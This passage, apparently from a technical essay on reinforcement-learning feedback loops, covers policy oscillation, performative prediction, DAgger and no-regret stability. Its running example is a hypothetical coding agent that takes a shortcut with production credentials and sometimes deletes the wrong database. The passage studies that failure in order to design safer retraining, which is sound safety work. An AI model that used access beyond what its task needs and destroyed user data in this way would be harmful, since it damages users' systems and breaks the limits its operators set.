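| Parabola weighted by RRRR's frequencies | 3.07 | 2.75 | 2.05 | 0.97 |
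| Parabola with equal weights | 2.24 | 2.41 | 1.80 | 0.41 |

Koller and Parr print these shares, which differ very slightly from the exact values of 1/820, 9/820, 81/820 and 729/820.

The true values rise from state 0 to state 1 and then fall. The frequency-weighted parabola falls throughout, so left looks best in every state and the next policy is LLLL. Because the problem is symmetric, LLLL leads back to RRRR, and the cycle never ends. Both policies earn 0.11 per step, so a developer would gain nothing by stopping the cycle and choosing between them.

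A parabola can't pass through all four true values, so the fit must be wrong somewhere. RRRR spends 729 times as long in state 3 as in state 0, so an error in state 3 counts 729 times as much as an equal error in state 0. The fit is almost perfect in state 3 and has its largest error, 0.50, in state 0. That error hardly affects a prediction of what RRRR will earn, but it reverses the order of states 0 and 1, so the new policy goes left from state 0. LLLL then spends 89% of its time in state 0, where the estimate was worst.

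Equal weights give a less accurate fit for RRRR, with a root-mean-square error of 0.53 instead of 0.02, averaged over the states RRRR visits. But the fit puts states 0 and 1 in the right order, and the next policy is RLLL, the same one that the true values would give. RLLL earns 0.52 per step, and the following round reaches RRLL.

The frequencies under RRRR were exactly right for that policy but were the wrong weights for choosing the next one. A careful coding agent could have the same problem. It seldom takes the shortcut, so its estimate of the shortcut's danger could be far off without raising its training loss much. If the estimate were too low, the next agent would go back to taking the shortcut.

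Earlier methods used the policy's own frequencies as weights because they estimated values by repeated approximation, and the proofs that this converges required weights close to those frequencies. Koller and Parr instead solve for the fit directly, which works with any weights for all but finitely many discount factors.

### Exact on every visited state

A better fit on the states the agent visits does not solve the problem. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, construct three examples in which that fit is perfect. In each, the agent starts in state A and goes either left through B and D, for a total reward of 0, or right through C and E, for a total reward of 2. The approximation must give B and E the same value, and C and D the same value. The examples differ only in when the rewards arrive along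 each path, which changes the true values of the states.

| | True values of B and D (left path) | True values of C and E (right path) | Estimates for left and right after running left | Estimates for left and right after running right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed point | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 0 and 1 | 3 and 2 | Alternates forever |
| Two fixed points | 0, −1 | 2, −1 | 0 and −1 | −1 and 2 | Depends on the start |
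| Worse policy only | 0, −1 | 2, 3 | 0 and −1 | 3 and 2 | Always ends on the left |

In the first example, an agent that goes left learns that B is worth 0 and D is worth 1. Since C shares its value with D, going right looks worth 1, and the agent switches. It then learns that C is worth 2 and E is worth 3. B shares its value with E, so going left looks worth 3, and the agent switches back.

In the third example, going right is optimal, and the approximation can represent the values along the right-hand path exactly. Yet one round of training permanently moves the agent off that path. In all three examples, a developer who compared the estimates with the deployed agent's logs would find no error, because all the errors are on the path the agent isn't taking.

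The second example settles on the worse policy if the first agent goes right in at most a quarter of episodes. The coding loop's outcome can also depend on where it starts. Practice with ambiguous deletes might make the agent more willing to use production credentials, not less. If the next p were 60h − 0.1, again kept between 0 and 1, agents that started with p above 0.468 would end up always taking the shortcut, and those that started below it would end up never taking it. Two almost identical agents that started on either side of 0.468 could therefore finish with hazard frequencies of 0.02 and 0.0002.

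Equal weights solved Koller and Parr's problem but only partly help here. If all four states counted equally whatever the policy, each shared value would be an average of two true values and would no longer change from round to round. In the second example, left would look worth −0.5 and right 0.5, so the agent would choose correctly from any start. In the first, left and right would both look worth 1.5. In the third, left would look worth 1.5 and right 0.5, and training would still end on the worse policy. Young and Sutton add that fixing the distribution in advance can limit how good the final policy gets.

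Smaller steps are another possible remedy. Greedy methods such as policy iteration switch completely to the action that looks best, whereas policy-gradient methods adjust the action probabilities gradually. *A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate policy iteration* treats many greedy methods as a limiting case of policy-gradient methods and derives an algorithm that interpolates between the two. This is similar to lowering b in the coding loop.

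Young and Sutton's experiments suggest that small steps stop the cycling but do not prevent a poor result. They tried two *actor-critic* algorithms, which use estimated values to adjust a policy gradually. In the first example, both settled on a random mixture for which the two paths looked equally good. By the paper's formulas, that happens when the agent goes right half the time, which earns 1 per episode instead of 2. In the third example, both algorithms consistently ended on the worse policy, over 30 runs each. Q-learning, a greedy method, first moved towards the better policy but also ended on the worse one.

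The exception is a policy-gradient method that uses the rewards of complete episodes instead of estimated values. It follows an unbiased estimate of the true gradient, so the best policy the model can represent is always a fixed point, and suitably shrinking steps rule out cycles. It may still stop at a local optimum, and its updates are noisier. GRPO is close to this method because it scores whole responses without a learned value function, but it also uses clipping and reuses slightly old responses, so the guarantee does not strictly apply. Training on staged hazards with a measured weight would remove this protection, because the gradient would again leave out how the agent's choices affect h.

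### How much a cycle can cost

Cycles like these are common in approximate policy iteration. Bertsekas (2018), in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explains them by dividing the possible parameter values into regions, one for each greedy policy. A cycle occurs when the parameters keep crossing the boundaries between regions. Sometimes the parameters converge to a point on a boundary while the policy keeps switching, which researchers call *chattering*. Converged parameters are therefore not evidence that the agent's behaviour has settled.

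According to Bertsekas, there is no guarantee that the policies in a cycle are good, and often no way to check how they compare with the optimal one. The known error bounds show the difference convergence makes. If the estimated values are within δ of the true values in every state, the policies eventually come within

2γδ/(1 − γ)²

of the optimal value, where γ is the discount factor. If the policies also converge, the bound improves to 2γδ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the first bound is 198 and the second is 1.98. An agent that earns between 0 and 1 per step can never lose more than 100 in total, so only the second bound is informative.

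Even the better bound requires accuracy in every state, including those the agent never visits, which a frequency-weighted fit does not provide. But Bertsekas notes that the bounds are often pessimistic in practice and that a few rounds usually bring most of the eventual improvement. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) lists oscillation and convergence to the worst policy among the known effects of approximation, and proposes a method called Reliable Policy Iteration to avoid them. In a simulation of inventory control, this method learned faster and found better policies than approximate versions of three older methods.

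### Whether large networks cycle

Koller and Parr's parabola has three parameters to fit four states. A modern network has millions or billions, so it might fit every state well enough to avoid these cycles.

The best evidence for this reply comes from *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022), which measured how often the highest-valued action changes while a network learns to play Atari games. With DoubleDQN, a common algorithm, it changed in about 9% of states after a single update. More than 50 practitioners estimated how many updates a 10% change would take, and their median answer was 1,000. Over a training run, the highest-valued action in an average state changes about a million times.

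Schaul and colleagues doubt that this *policy churn* is the oscillation that Bertsekas describes, because their networks should be able to approximate any value function reasonably well. In their experiments, networks with more or wider layers showed more churn. If limited capacity were the cause, they should have shown less. Churn also continued when the researchers froze the distribution of training data, so shifting state frequencies were not its main cause. They attribute it to noisy updates in a network where every update affects all states. Much of the churn is harmless. In the game Pong, the preferred action kept changing in about 5% of states per update after the score had stopped improving.

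A network needs more capacity than it takes to represent the optimal policy's values, because training also depends on the values of the other policies it passes through. In *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, Gopalan and Thoppe (2022) ran a version of DQN on a problem with two states and two actions, using an approximation that could represent the optimal values exactly. Three runs began with the same parameters, chosen so that the first policy was close to optimal. One converged to the optimal policy, one converged to a worse policy, and one ended up alternating between two worse policies.

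Young and Sutton tested small neural networks on versions of their three examples. With four hidden units, the networks learned good policies in all of them, though very slowly in the third. With two, they oscillated in the first example. In the second, many runs first approached the worse policy, but all of them eventually found the better one. In the third, 23 of 30 runs ended on the worse policy and the other 7 oscillated. Young and Sutton also point out that limited capacity is less of a problem in Atari. A game takes up 2 to 4 kilobytes, while the parameters of a leading agent at the time took up more than 4,000 kilobytes. A coding agent's files, servers and users are far more varied than an Atari game, so even a very large model may have to trade accuracy in some situations for accuracy in others.

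In the coding loop, the model's capacity affects the loop by changing b. A model that could learn the best behaviour for every state separately would have b = 0, because the hazard weight would not change what it learned, and the loop would settle at once. Byrd and Lipton's finding that importance weights lose their influence late in training suggests that b might be small for a large network trained for a long time, and larger if the developer stops early. Large models seem likely to cycle less than these examples do, but b is still worth measuring.

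### A poor policy that is stable from the start

Capacity does not help when the environment's reaction to the agent makes a poor policy stable. Mandal and colleagues prove that a stable policy exists whenever rewards and transitions respond smoothly to the deployed policy, but their proof does not establish how good the stable policy is.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, simulated an environment with five states and four actions, small enough to represent exactly. The reward for an action equals the probability with which the deployed policy takes it. The starting policy takes each action a quarter of the time, so every action earns ¼ and none looks better than another in the environment this policy creates. The training objective also includes a bonus for randomness, which favours leaving the policy as it is. Repeated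 retraining stayed at the starting policy for the whole experiment, about 400 rounds. Always taking the same action would have earned 1 per step instead of ¼.

Starting from a better policy would not have helped. If the developer deployed the policy that always takes one action and then retrained fully, that action's probability would fall to 71% after one round, 53% after two and 41% after three, and would keep falling back toward 25%. Each round makes the agent favor the action less, which reduces the reward for favoring it, so the next round weakens the preference further.

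Chen and Huang's own algorithm improved steadily from the same starting point. It makes small random changes to the current policy, measures how well each changed policy does in the environment that policy would produce, and adjusts the current policy in the direction that improves performance. They prove that under certain conditions, including a strong enough bonus for randomness, the algorithm comes as close as desired to a performatively optimal policy. But it used about 800,000 evaluations, testing 1,000 pairs of changed policies at each of 401 steps. That was feasible because the simulation's rules were known. For a coding agent, each evaluation would mean deploying a new version and waiting for its users to react.

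### Situations the agent avoids

The starting policy in Chen and Huang's simulation tried every action equally often, so more exploration would not have revealed anything better. In other cases, a poor policy lasts because the agent has no recent evidence about the alternative.

Suppose the shortcut saves the coding agent 1 unit of loss per episode, and a wrong deletion adds 300. The shortcut raises the probability of an ambiguous delete by 0.0198, so it adds an expected loss of 0.0198 × 300 × f = 5.94f, where f is the failure rate given the hazard. The shortcut is worth taking if f is below 0.168. When the agent last practised, it failed in 30% of ambiguous deletes, so it learned to avoid the shortcut. Training on other tasks has since reduced its failure rate to 1%, so the shortcut would now add an expected 0.06 units of loss and save 1. But the agent never takes the shortcut, so its logs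 don't show the improvement. Measuring again gives h = 0.0002, which looks like a success and gives no reason to change the policy.

This kind of policy is *self-confirming* because an agent that avoids a situation gathers no evidence that it could handle it, so its excessive caution can last indefinitely. Retraining on deployment data tends to correct overconfidence, but only after the agent has done real harm. For example, an agent that believed its failure rate was 1% when it was really 30% would take the shortcut and make a wrong deletion about once in 167 attempts.

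Bertsekas calls the underlying problem inadequate exploration. A policy generates little data about the states it seldom reaches, so estimates for those states may be very inaccurate and distort the next policy. The problem is worst when the environment and the policy involve little randomness, because the agent then keeps seeing the same few states.

Schaul and colleagues found that in Atari games, churn, the rapid change of the policy during learning, often let the agent learn well even without deliberate random actions. In another test, they removed much of the churn from the agent's behaviour by having it act with a copy of the network that they updated only every 120,000 frames. When they also removed the random actions, performance collapsed in most of the games. An agent whose policy stays fixed between updates can fail to collect the data it needs to improve.

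Random actions are far more dangerous for an agent with access to a live database than for one playing Atari. Bertsekas's other remedy, running many short simulations from a varied set of states, is more suitable. A developer can do this by staging hazards in a sandbox, provided they keep including situations the current agent avoids. In the example, one failure in a hundred staged ambiguous deletes would show that f is well below 0.168, without any attempts in production.

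## Learning from all past policies instead of the latest one

When b = 60, the coding loop cycles because each round of training uses only the latest measurement. Suppose the developer instead sets the weight to the average of all the hazard frequencies measured so far. The first agent has h = 0.0101, so the second stops taking the shortcut and has h = 0.0002, as before. The average of those two measurements is 0.00515, so training with that weight gives a third agent with p = 0.29 and h = 0.0060. The fourth has h = 0.0056, and later measurements approach 0.0055, the stable frequency that plain retraining moved away from.

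The average settles because each new measurement moves it less. If the average of n measurements is off by e, the next measured frequency is off by −1.188e, and the new average is off by

(n − 1.188)/(n + 1) · e,

which is always smaller in size than e. A larger b puts a larger number in place of 1.188, so the average may swing widely at first, but it still settles once n is large enough.

Averaging prevents overreaction, but it only slows runaway feedback. Consider the rule next p = 60h − 0.1, where practice makes the agent bolder. After 17 rounds of plain retraining, an agent that starts at p = 0.5 always takes the shortcut. With averaging, p rises far more slowly and is only about 0.55 after 100 rounds. An agent that starts just below the tipping point of 0.468 moves toward the safe policy at p = 0 just as slowly.

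The averaged frequency is also the true hazard frequency of a policy mixture the developer could deploy, in which one of the past agents is drawn at random for each episode. Much of the theory about learning from past policies gives guarantees for such a mixture instead of for the latest agent.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues developed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to stop the compounding errors of a learner that imitates a teacher. It works as follows:

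1. Record the teacher doing the task, and train a first policy to imitate it.
2. Run the trained policy, and have the teacher label every state it reaches with the action the teacher would take there.
3. Add these labelled states to all the earlier ones, and train the next policy on the whole collection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In the coding example, a student that loads production credentials will sometimes reach an ambiguous delete. The teacher might label that situation "ask the user". That label is correct whichever version of the student got there, so the developer can reuse it in every later round. Old reinforcement learning records are harder to reuse, because the reward in them depends on what the old agent did next.

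One test counted how often a kart in a video game fell off a track floating in space. A linear controller steered the kart using a small image of the screen. Training on more laps by the human expert did not reduce the number of falls. The expert's laps were nearly identical and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In each round, DAgger added about 1,000 labelled images from one lap driven by the learner, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell. With an earlier method that mixes old and new policies at random, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

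How much the old data help depends on how strongly the policy influences its own inputs. In the platform game *Super Mario Bros.*, a method that replaced its policy completely in each round was unstable. The same method did about as well as DAgger at reading handwritten words one letter at a time, where the policy affects only one small part of its input, the previous letter it predicted.

### Regret and the guarantee

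The guarantee for DAgger comes from *online learning*, where a learner chooses a model in each round, then sees the loss function for that round and updates. Let ℓ_i(π) be the average loss of policy π in the states that the i-th policy, π_i, visits. After N rounds, the learner's *regret* is

Regret(N) = Σ ℓ_i(π_i) − min over π of Σ ℓ_i(π).

The first sum is the learner's total loss, and the second is the total loss of the single policy that would have done best on the same states. A *no-regret* algorithm makes Regret(N)/N approach zero, even if an adversary picks each loss function after seeing the learner's choice. This guarantee therefore holds when the policy itself changes the states it visits.

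Dividing by N and rearranging gives

average of ℓ_i(π_i) = ε_N + Regret(N)/N,

where ε_N is the average loss of the best single policy on all the states visited. The left-hand side is the loss of each policy in its own states, which is what a developer cares about. At least one policy in the sequence must do as well as the average.

Training on everything so far is an online algorithm called *follow the leader*. It has low regret if every loss function is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least γ. By round n, new data make up only 1/n of the collection. If the gradient is at most G, the new data can move the best fit by at most about G/(γn), which adds at most about G²/(γn) to the regret. The sum of 1/n over N rounds is roughly ln N. A more careful calculation gives a regret of at most G²/(2γ) · (ln N + 1), so the average regret falls almost as fast as 1/N.

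Ross and colleagues conclude that, over an episode of T steps, the cost of some policy in the sequence exceeds the teacher's by at most uTε_N plus a term that does not grow with T. As before, u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher then takes over. With T = 100, u = 5 and an error rate of 0.001, uTε_N is 0.5, whereas the bound for training only on the teacher's states is 10. If one wrong action can ruin the whole episode, u can be as large as T and the improvement disappears.

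Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Accelerating Imitation Learning with Predictive Models* that the guarantee also holds for a policy drawn at random from the sequence, but not necessarily for the last one. They also explain that low regret leads to good behaviour here because a policy that copies the teacher perfectly has zero loss in every state. If the model can represent such a policy, ε_N is zero whatever states the learner visits. Most other losses do not have this property. For example, an agent's expected reward can be low in a bad situation even if the agent does everything right from then on.

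Cheng and colleagues also observe that the next loss function is partly predictable, because the environment and the teacher stay the same from round to round, and that DAgger doesn't use this. Their algorithms learn a model of how the loss changes with the policy. If that model can represent the true relationship, the error falls as fast as 1/N² instead of (ln N)/N.

### A stable mixture for any distribution map

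Farina and Perdomo apply the same reasoning to performative prediction, where deploying model θ produces data from D(θ). They call a mixture of models δ-stable if no single model's loss on the data the mixture produces is more than δ below the mixture's own loss. They prove that if a no-regret algorithm deploys models θ_1 to θ_N, the mixture that picks one of them uniformly at random is Regret(N)/N-stable. The theorem makes no assumption about D, so the data can change abruptly or strongly in response to the model, and both the questions people ask and the outcomes can change.

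To see why, pick any rival model θ′. In each round, compare its loss with that of the deployed model θ_i, once on the single example the learner saw and once on average over D(θ_i). The two comparisons differ only by sampling noise, which averages to zero because the learner fixed θ_i before drawing the example. On the examples the learner saw, the total loss of θ′ can be lower than that of the deployed models by at most the regret. The same bound therefore holds in expectation for the total of the losses averaged over each D(θ_i). This argument holds however D(θ_i) relates to D(θ_j).

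The speed depends on the loss function and the learner. In the table, W is the largest distance between two allowed models, and d is the number of parameters.

| Loss | Learner | Stable to within |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | Training on all past data | G²/(2γ) · (ln N + 1)/N |
| Convex | Gradient descent with shrinking steps | 1.5GW/√N |
| Squared or logistic loss, linear model | Online Newton step, which also uses curvature | A multiple of d · (ln N)/N |

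Gradient descent takes one step per round on the newest data and stores no old examples. Because the steps shrink, earlier rounds still influence the current model.

The theorem covers the example in which the outcome y is 1 for models below ½ and 0 otherwise, so plain retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. With squared error, training on all past outcomes sets θ to their average. Starting from 0, the models are 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, 3/7 and so on, approaching ½. No single model is stable, but the mixture becomes stable, and in this case its loss also approaches the optimal value of ¼.

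When hazards are severe, the guarantee can take many rounds to become useful. In the example where θ is a level of caution and the loss in the hazardous situation is 300(1 − θ)², a single hazard example can have a gradient of 600, while γ is 2. A developer who trains on one example per round would need about 16 million rounds to bring the bound down to 0.1. If the developer instead measures the whole distribution accurately in each round, the largest gradient is about 6 and γ is about 2.7, so the bound reaches 0.1 after roughly 490 rounds. Collecting many episodes per deployment therefore helps much more than deploying often.

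Farina and Perdomo extend the result to several developers whose models affect each other's data. Earlier convergence results for that case required the sum of the squared feedback factors to be below 1, which rules out four developers with a factor of 0.6 each. If each developer uses a no-regret algorithm, their joint history is stable without any such condition.

The data can also depend on every model deployed so far, for example when users take weeks to trust an agent with harder tasks. The result is then weaker, because it shows only that no fixed model would have done much better on the data that appeared. The mixture might produce different data if the developer deployed it again.

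### What stability leaves open

A mixture of past agents may be stable even if no single agent in it is. A no-regret algorithm's guarantee applies to the mixture, so a developer who deploys only the last agent loses it. To keep the guarantee, the developer must keep choosing at random among past agents, which means knowingly giving some customers an older and perhaps worse one. That would be hard to justify for a coding agent with production access.

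Stability also does not ensure a low rate of harm. As with a single stable model, the comparison leaves out the term f∇h, so it ignores whether an alternative would make the hazard rarer. Farina and Perdomo note that, in the worst cases, a stable solution can maximize performative risk.

A mixture with a small δ can also still fail in rare situations. If a hazard arises in 1 episode in 10,000 and a wrong deletion has a loss of 300 units, failing every time adds only 0.03 to the average loss. A mixture that is stable to within 0.03 could therefore delete the wrong database every time the situation arises. To rule that out, δ has to be well below the hazard frequency multiplied by the loss.

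A more basic problem for neural networks is that an approximately stable mixture may not exist if the loss is not convex. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows this with an example. Suppose θ lies between 0 and 1, the loss is 1 − (z − θ)², and deploying θ produces the outcome z = θ. Every model then has the maximum loss of 1 on its own data. On the data produced by any mixture, either θ = 0 or θ = 1 would have had an average loss at least ¼ lower than the mixture's.

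An agent with only two possible policies can have the same problem. Suppose one policy always takes the shortcut, the other never does, and training prefers the second whenever the hazard weight h is above 0.0055. The first policy produces h = 0.02, which favours the second, and the second produces h = 0.0002, which favours the first. If the developer keeps averaging all the measurements, the average approaches 0.0055, but the agent keeps switching between the policies and takes the shortcut in about 27% of rounds. Either policy alone would have had a lower loss on the combined data than this mixture did.

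### Fewer deployments

No-regret algorithms can require thousands of deployments. With G = W = 1, the bound for gradient descent reaches 0.01 after 22,500 rounds. A large company might be able to replace a model only a few dozen times a year. For convex losses, Farina and Perdomo's algorithm needs only about d · log(1/δ) deployments, up to smaller factors.

The method eliminates models in stages, starting with the whole set of allowed models. At each stage, the developer deploys a model near the middle of the remaining set and measures the gradient of its loss on the data it produces. The gradient divides the set in two, and the developer discards the half in which every model is no better than the deployed one on those data. Once the remaining set is small enough, no allowed model can beat every deployed model by more than a small margin when each comparison uses the deployed model's own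 data. The minimax theorem from game theory then guarantees that the deployed models can be weighted so that no allowed model beats them by more than that margin on average. The developer can compute the weights without further deployments.

With one parameter, this is ordinary bisection. In the example where the outcome jumps at ½, the developer deploys ½, ¼, ⅜, 7/16 and so on. After ten deployments, an equal mixture of the first and last models is stable to within 0.0005. The bound for training on all past data guarantees that accuracy only after about 22,000 rounds.

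The factor d makes the method impractical for tuning a whole language model. At δ = 0.01, a model with a billion parameters would need billions of deployments, while the bound for gradient descent does not depend on d. Farina and Perdomo prove that d · log(1/δ) deployments are necessary in the worst case, but only when δ is smaller than 1/d. The method might suit a developer who leaves the model unchanged and tunes a few settings around it, such as how readily the software asks for approval, if the loss is convex in those settings.

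If the feedback factor εβ/γ is at most 1, the developer can average the mixture's parameters to get a single stable model instead of randomising. This holds even when the factor is exactly 1, a case where earlier methods had no guarantee with finite data.

### Using part of the history

A developer may not want to keep every old dataset. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) study retraining on weighted combinations of past datasets. They look for convergence to a single model instead of a mixture. Combining datasets does not change which models can be stable, compared with plain retraining. Averaging the last two datasets guarantees convergence for feedback factors up to about 1.155, compared with 1 for plain retraining. This result applies to a setting related to that of Mofakhami and colleagues, where the data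 depend on a model's predictions.

That improvement is small, and their lower bounds show that it cannot be very large in general. Under the original conditions of Perdomo and colleagues, for some problems no combination of past datasets can lower the factor that multiplies the error each round to less than half its usual value.

The coding loop gains more because its only problem is overreaction. Averaging the last m measurements raises the limit on b from about 50.5 to about 50.5m, so averaging the last two is enough when b = 60. This works because the low and high measurements partly cancel in the average, which would not happen if the errors all pointed the same way.

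Khorsandi and colleagues also tested different amounts of history in a simulated credit market, where rejected applicants could change some of their features and reapply. The researchers measured how much deploying each model changed its loss, averaged over 500 runs. Using two datasets instead of one cut this change nearly in half, especially in early rounds. Larger windows reduced it further, but by less each time, and the latest half of the history worked almost as well as all of it. Memory and training time grew in proportion to the amount of data kept.

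### Why policies are harder than predictors

A developer can easily evaluate an alternative predictor on old data by running it on the same examples. An alternative policy is harder to evaluate this way because it would have reached different states, and the old records may contain little information about them. Mandal shows that, for this reason, the result for mixtures of predictors does not fully apply to policies.

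In Mandal's definitions, the stability gap of a mixture is the most that any rival policy π′ appears to gain over it:

gap = 1/(1 − γ) · max over π′ of the average over π of Σ d(s) · A(s, π′).

The average is over policies π in the mixture, and the sum is over states. A(s, π′) is the average advantage of the actions that π′ takes in state s, in the environment that π produces. As with single policies, d(s) in the *local* gap is how often π visits state s, and in the *global* gap it is how often π′ would visit it.

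Mandal's algorithm can always make the local gap small. It keeps separate action probabilities for each state. After each deployment, it multiplies the probability of action a in state s by e^(η · d(s) · Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the value of taking a in s and η sets the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The local gap of the equal mixture of all the deployed policies shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, however the environment reacts.

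The 20-stage *survival chain* shows why this is not enough once the environment can react. In each stage, the unsafe action ends the episode in failure 10% of the time. The first action is always the safe one in environment A, and the second is always the safe one in environment B. After each policy is deployed, the environment becomes whichever of the two that policy survives less often. An attacker who studied an agent's habits and set traps for its more common action would have a similar effect.

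Suppose a mixture contains two policies that both choose almost at random. One slightly favours the second action, so it gets environment A, and the other slightly favours the first, so it gets B. Like a fully random agent, both survive the whole chain with a probability of about 0.36. At any stage, the first action looks better in A and worse in B by the same amount. Both policies reach that stage equally often, so the advantages cancel and the local gap is practically zero.

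A rival policy that always takes the first action survives the whole chain in A, and survives in B with probability 0.9²⁰ = 0.12. If surviving the chain is worth 1, the rival's average is 0.56 and the global gap is 0.20. The local calculation misses this gain because it doesn't account for the rival reaching the last stage every time in A, where its choice is right, and much less often in B, where its choice is wrong. Mandal proves that for a chain like this no mixture of policies can have a global gap below 1/16. With only one stage, the local and global gaps are equal, as in ordinary prediction.

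A small global gap is possible if the environment's transitions cannot move far. Suppose that, whatever policy the developer deploys, the probabilities of the next state differ from those of some fixed reference environment by a total of at most ε_P for every state and action. They can still jump within that range, and rewards can react without limit. A version of the algorithm without the factor d(s) then brings the global gap down to an error floor of

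γε_P/(1 − γ)³.

With ε_P = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, the floor is 0.9 and the most an agent can earn is 10. With γ = 0.99, the floor is 990, far above the maximum of 100, so the guarantee is useless for long tasks unless the environment hardly reacts to the agent's policy.

Mandal also proves a lower bound on the expected global gap, using an example with one hidden action. This action succeeds more often than the others when the policy uses it less than half the time, and less often than the others when the policy uses it at least half the time. With K actions (at least 20) and at most K/(24ε_P²) recorded episodes, any algorithm has an expected global gap of at least γε_P/(8(1 − γ)) for some choice of hidden action. With 20 actions, ε_P = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 0.012 and applies up to about 830,000 episodes. The best achievable gap could therefore be far below 990. More data might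 remove this obstacle, but in a two-stage survival chain a smaller gap, proportional to ε_P², remains however much data the learner has.

In a coding environment that does not react to the agent, ε_P is zero and the floor disappears. The local version of the algorithm needs value estimates only in states the deployed agent visits, whereas the global version needs them in every state and gives rare states the same size of update as common ones. Using the global version in practice means staging situations the agent avoids and training on them without weighting them by frequency. The proof allows this because the policy has a separate table entry for each state, so learning in one state does not affect another, but a language model has no such table. With two actions and γ = 0.99, the proof guarantees a global gap below 1 only after about 35 million deployments.

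### DAgger for software-engineering agents

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant experiment with language models in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. They trained Qwen3 students with 4 and 8 billion parameters to fix real software bugs, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 coding model as the teacher. At each turn of a task, the program chose at random whether the student or the teacher would act. Whichever model acted, the student trained on the action the teacher chose for that turn.

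Training took five rounds of 512 tasks each. The teacher took every turn in the first round, 80% of turns in the second and 60% in the last three. In a second version, the student worked alone for up to 40 turns and then the teacher finished the task. The table shows the share of 466 tasks each student solved. The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of bug fixing.

| Training method | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
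|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Imitating successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style mixing of turns | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger-style training leads on-policy distillation by 3.9 points for the smaller student and 3.6 for the larger, or about 17 or 18 tasks. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so neither lead would be convincing alone, but the two students show similar leads. The lead over plain imitation is clearer. Plain imitation used only 684 successful runs, so part of that lead could come from DAgger-style training having more data, but a separate comparison with equal amounts of data suggests that this doesn't explain all of it. On 100 of the test tasks, the smaller student reached 26% with DAgger-style training, while imitation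 peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%.

The researchers also measured how much the student's token probabilities diverged from the teacher's in states the student reached itself. With plain imitation, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 with further training. With DAgger-style training, it stayed near 0.10. One would expect this pattern if training on the student's own states prevents drift.

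Despite its name, the method trains only on a fresh batch each round, making three passes over it, so earlier rounds affect later training only through the model's parameters. The teacher always takes at least 60% of the turns, so the student never trains on episodes it controls entirely. The results support having a teacher label the states a student reaches, but they do not test the value of keeping old datasets.

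The study did not count dangerous actions either. Li and colleagues also discarded every run that did not end with a valid patch, which improves training for bug fixing but could remove useful examples of hazards. For example, an agent that deletes its working directory and cannot continue would probably submit nothing, so the student would never learn from the teacher's advice on avoiding the deletion.

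### Old data and rare hazards

Keeping old data gives a developer many more hazards to learn from. Suppose the first coding agent runs for 10,000 episodes with p = 0.5, and then nine careful versions run for 10,000 episodes each with p = 0.05. The latest batch contains about 12 ambiguous deletes, while the full collection contains about 208, of which 101 came from the first agent.

Those extra examples also distort the frequency. The hazard appears in 0.208% of episodes in the full collection, 1.75 times as often as the current agent meets it. At that frequency, the coarse agent that must ask before every delete or before none would start asking when the loss from a wrong deletion exceeds about 480 units, but the correct break-even point for the current agent is 839. The excess frequency shrinks only as 1/N, so it would take 75 rounds to bring the frequency within 10% of the right value.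 The collection also underrepresents the careful route, which accounts for 9% of its hazards but 16% of those the current agent meets.

The developer can correct both errors by keeping the old examples and reweighting them. Ambiguous deletes from the shortcut make up 0.19% of the collection but occur in 0.1% of the current agent's episodes, so each gets a weight of 0.53. Those from the careful route get a weight of 1.05. The agent then learns from 208 hazards as if they had occurred as often as they do for the current agent.

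However, reweighting all the old data to match the latest measured frequencies removes the averaging that stopped the loop from cycling. With b = 60, a developer who did this would see the same swings as one who had kept no old data. The no-regret guarantee depends on leaving past data in the proportions in which they arrived.

A moving average is a reasonable compromise. If each new weight is halfway between the previous weight and the latest measurement, the loop with b = 60 gives measured frequencies of 0.0101, 0.0002, 0.0060, 0.0055 and 0.0055, so it settles faster than with a full average. It also adapts faster to lasting changes. If customers give the agent broader credentials after 20 rounds, a full average takes another 20 rounds to reflect half of the change, while the moving average takes one. But if the agent's behaviour jumps at a threshold, a moving average that gives new data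 a fixed share will keep swinging around that threshold. Reducing the share narrows the swings but also slows the response to real changes.

Some old examples are misleading at any weight. Now that PocketOS's hosting provider delays deletions, a record that treats the same delete command as irreversible overstates the harm it does. Other examples are redundant and leave less room for better ones. In the *Super Mario Bros.* experiment, early policies often got stuck against an obstacle and may have filled the data with nearly identical states. Ross and colleagues got a slightly higher average distance per stage (3,030 instead of 2,980) when the expert took over part of the time in early rounds. They suggest that the expert freed the character and so produced more varied data. A developer collecting hazards from an early agent could similarly stop recording after the first few near-identical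 deletes and have the teacher continue the task.

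## Forgetting hazards that have become rare

A careful agent may also need old hazard examples to stay careful. Suppose the coding agent makes several wrong deletions and learns to avoid the shortcut. Its new episodes then contain hardly any ambiguous deletes. As the developer keeps training on those episodes, updates that improve other work also change how the agent treats production credentials, and no example in the data corrects the change. Eventually the agent takes the shortcut again, makes another wrong deletion, and has to relearn to avoid it.

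*Catastrophic forgetting* occurs when a neural network loses an ability because its training has moved on to other data. In most studies, the experimenter causes this by switching tasks. Here the task stays the same, but the agent's avoidance of a hazard removes examples of it from the training data.

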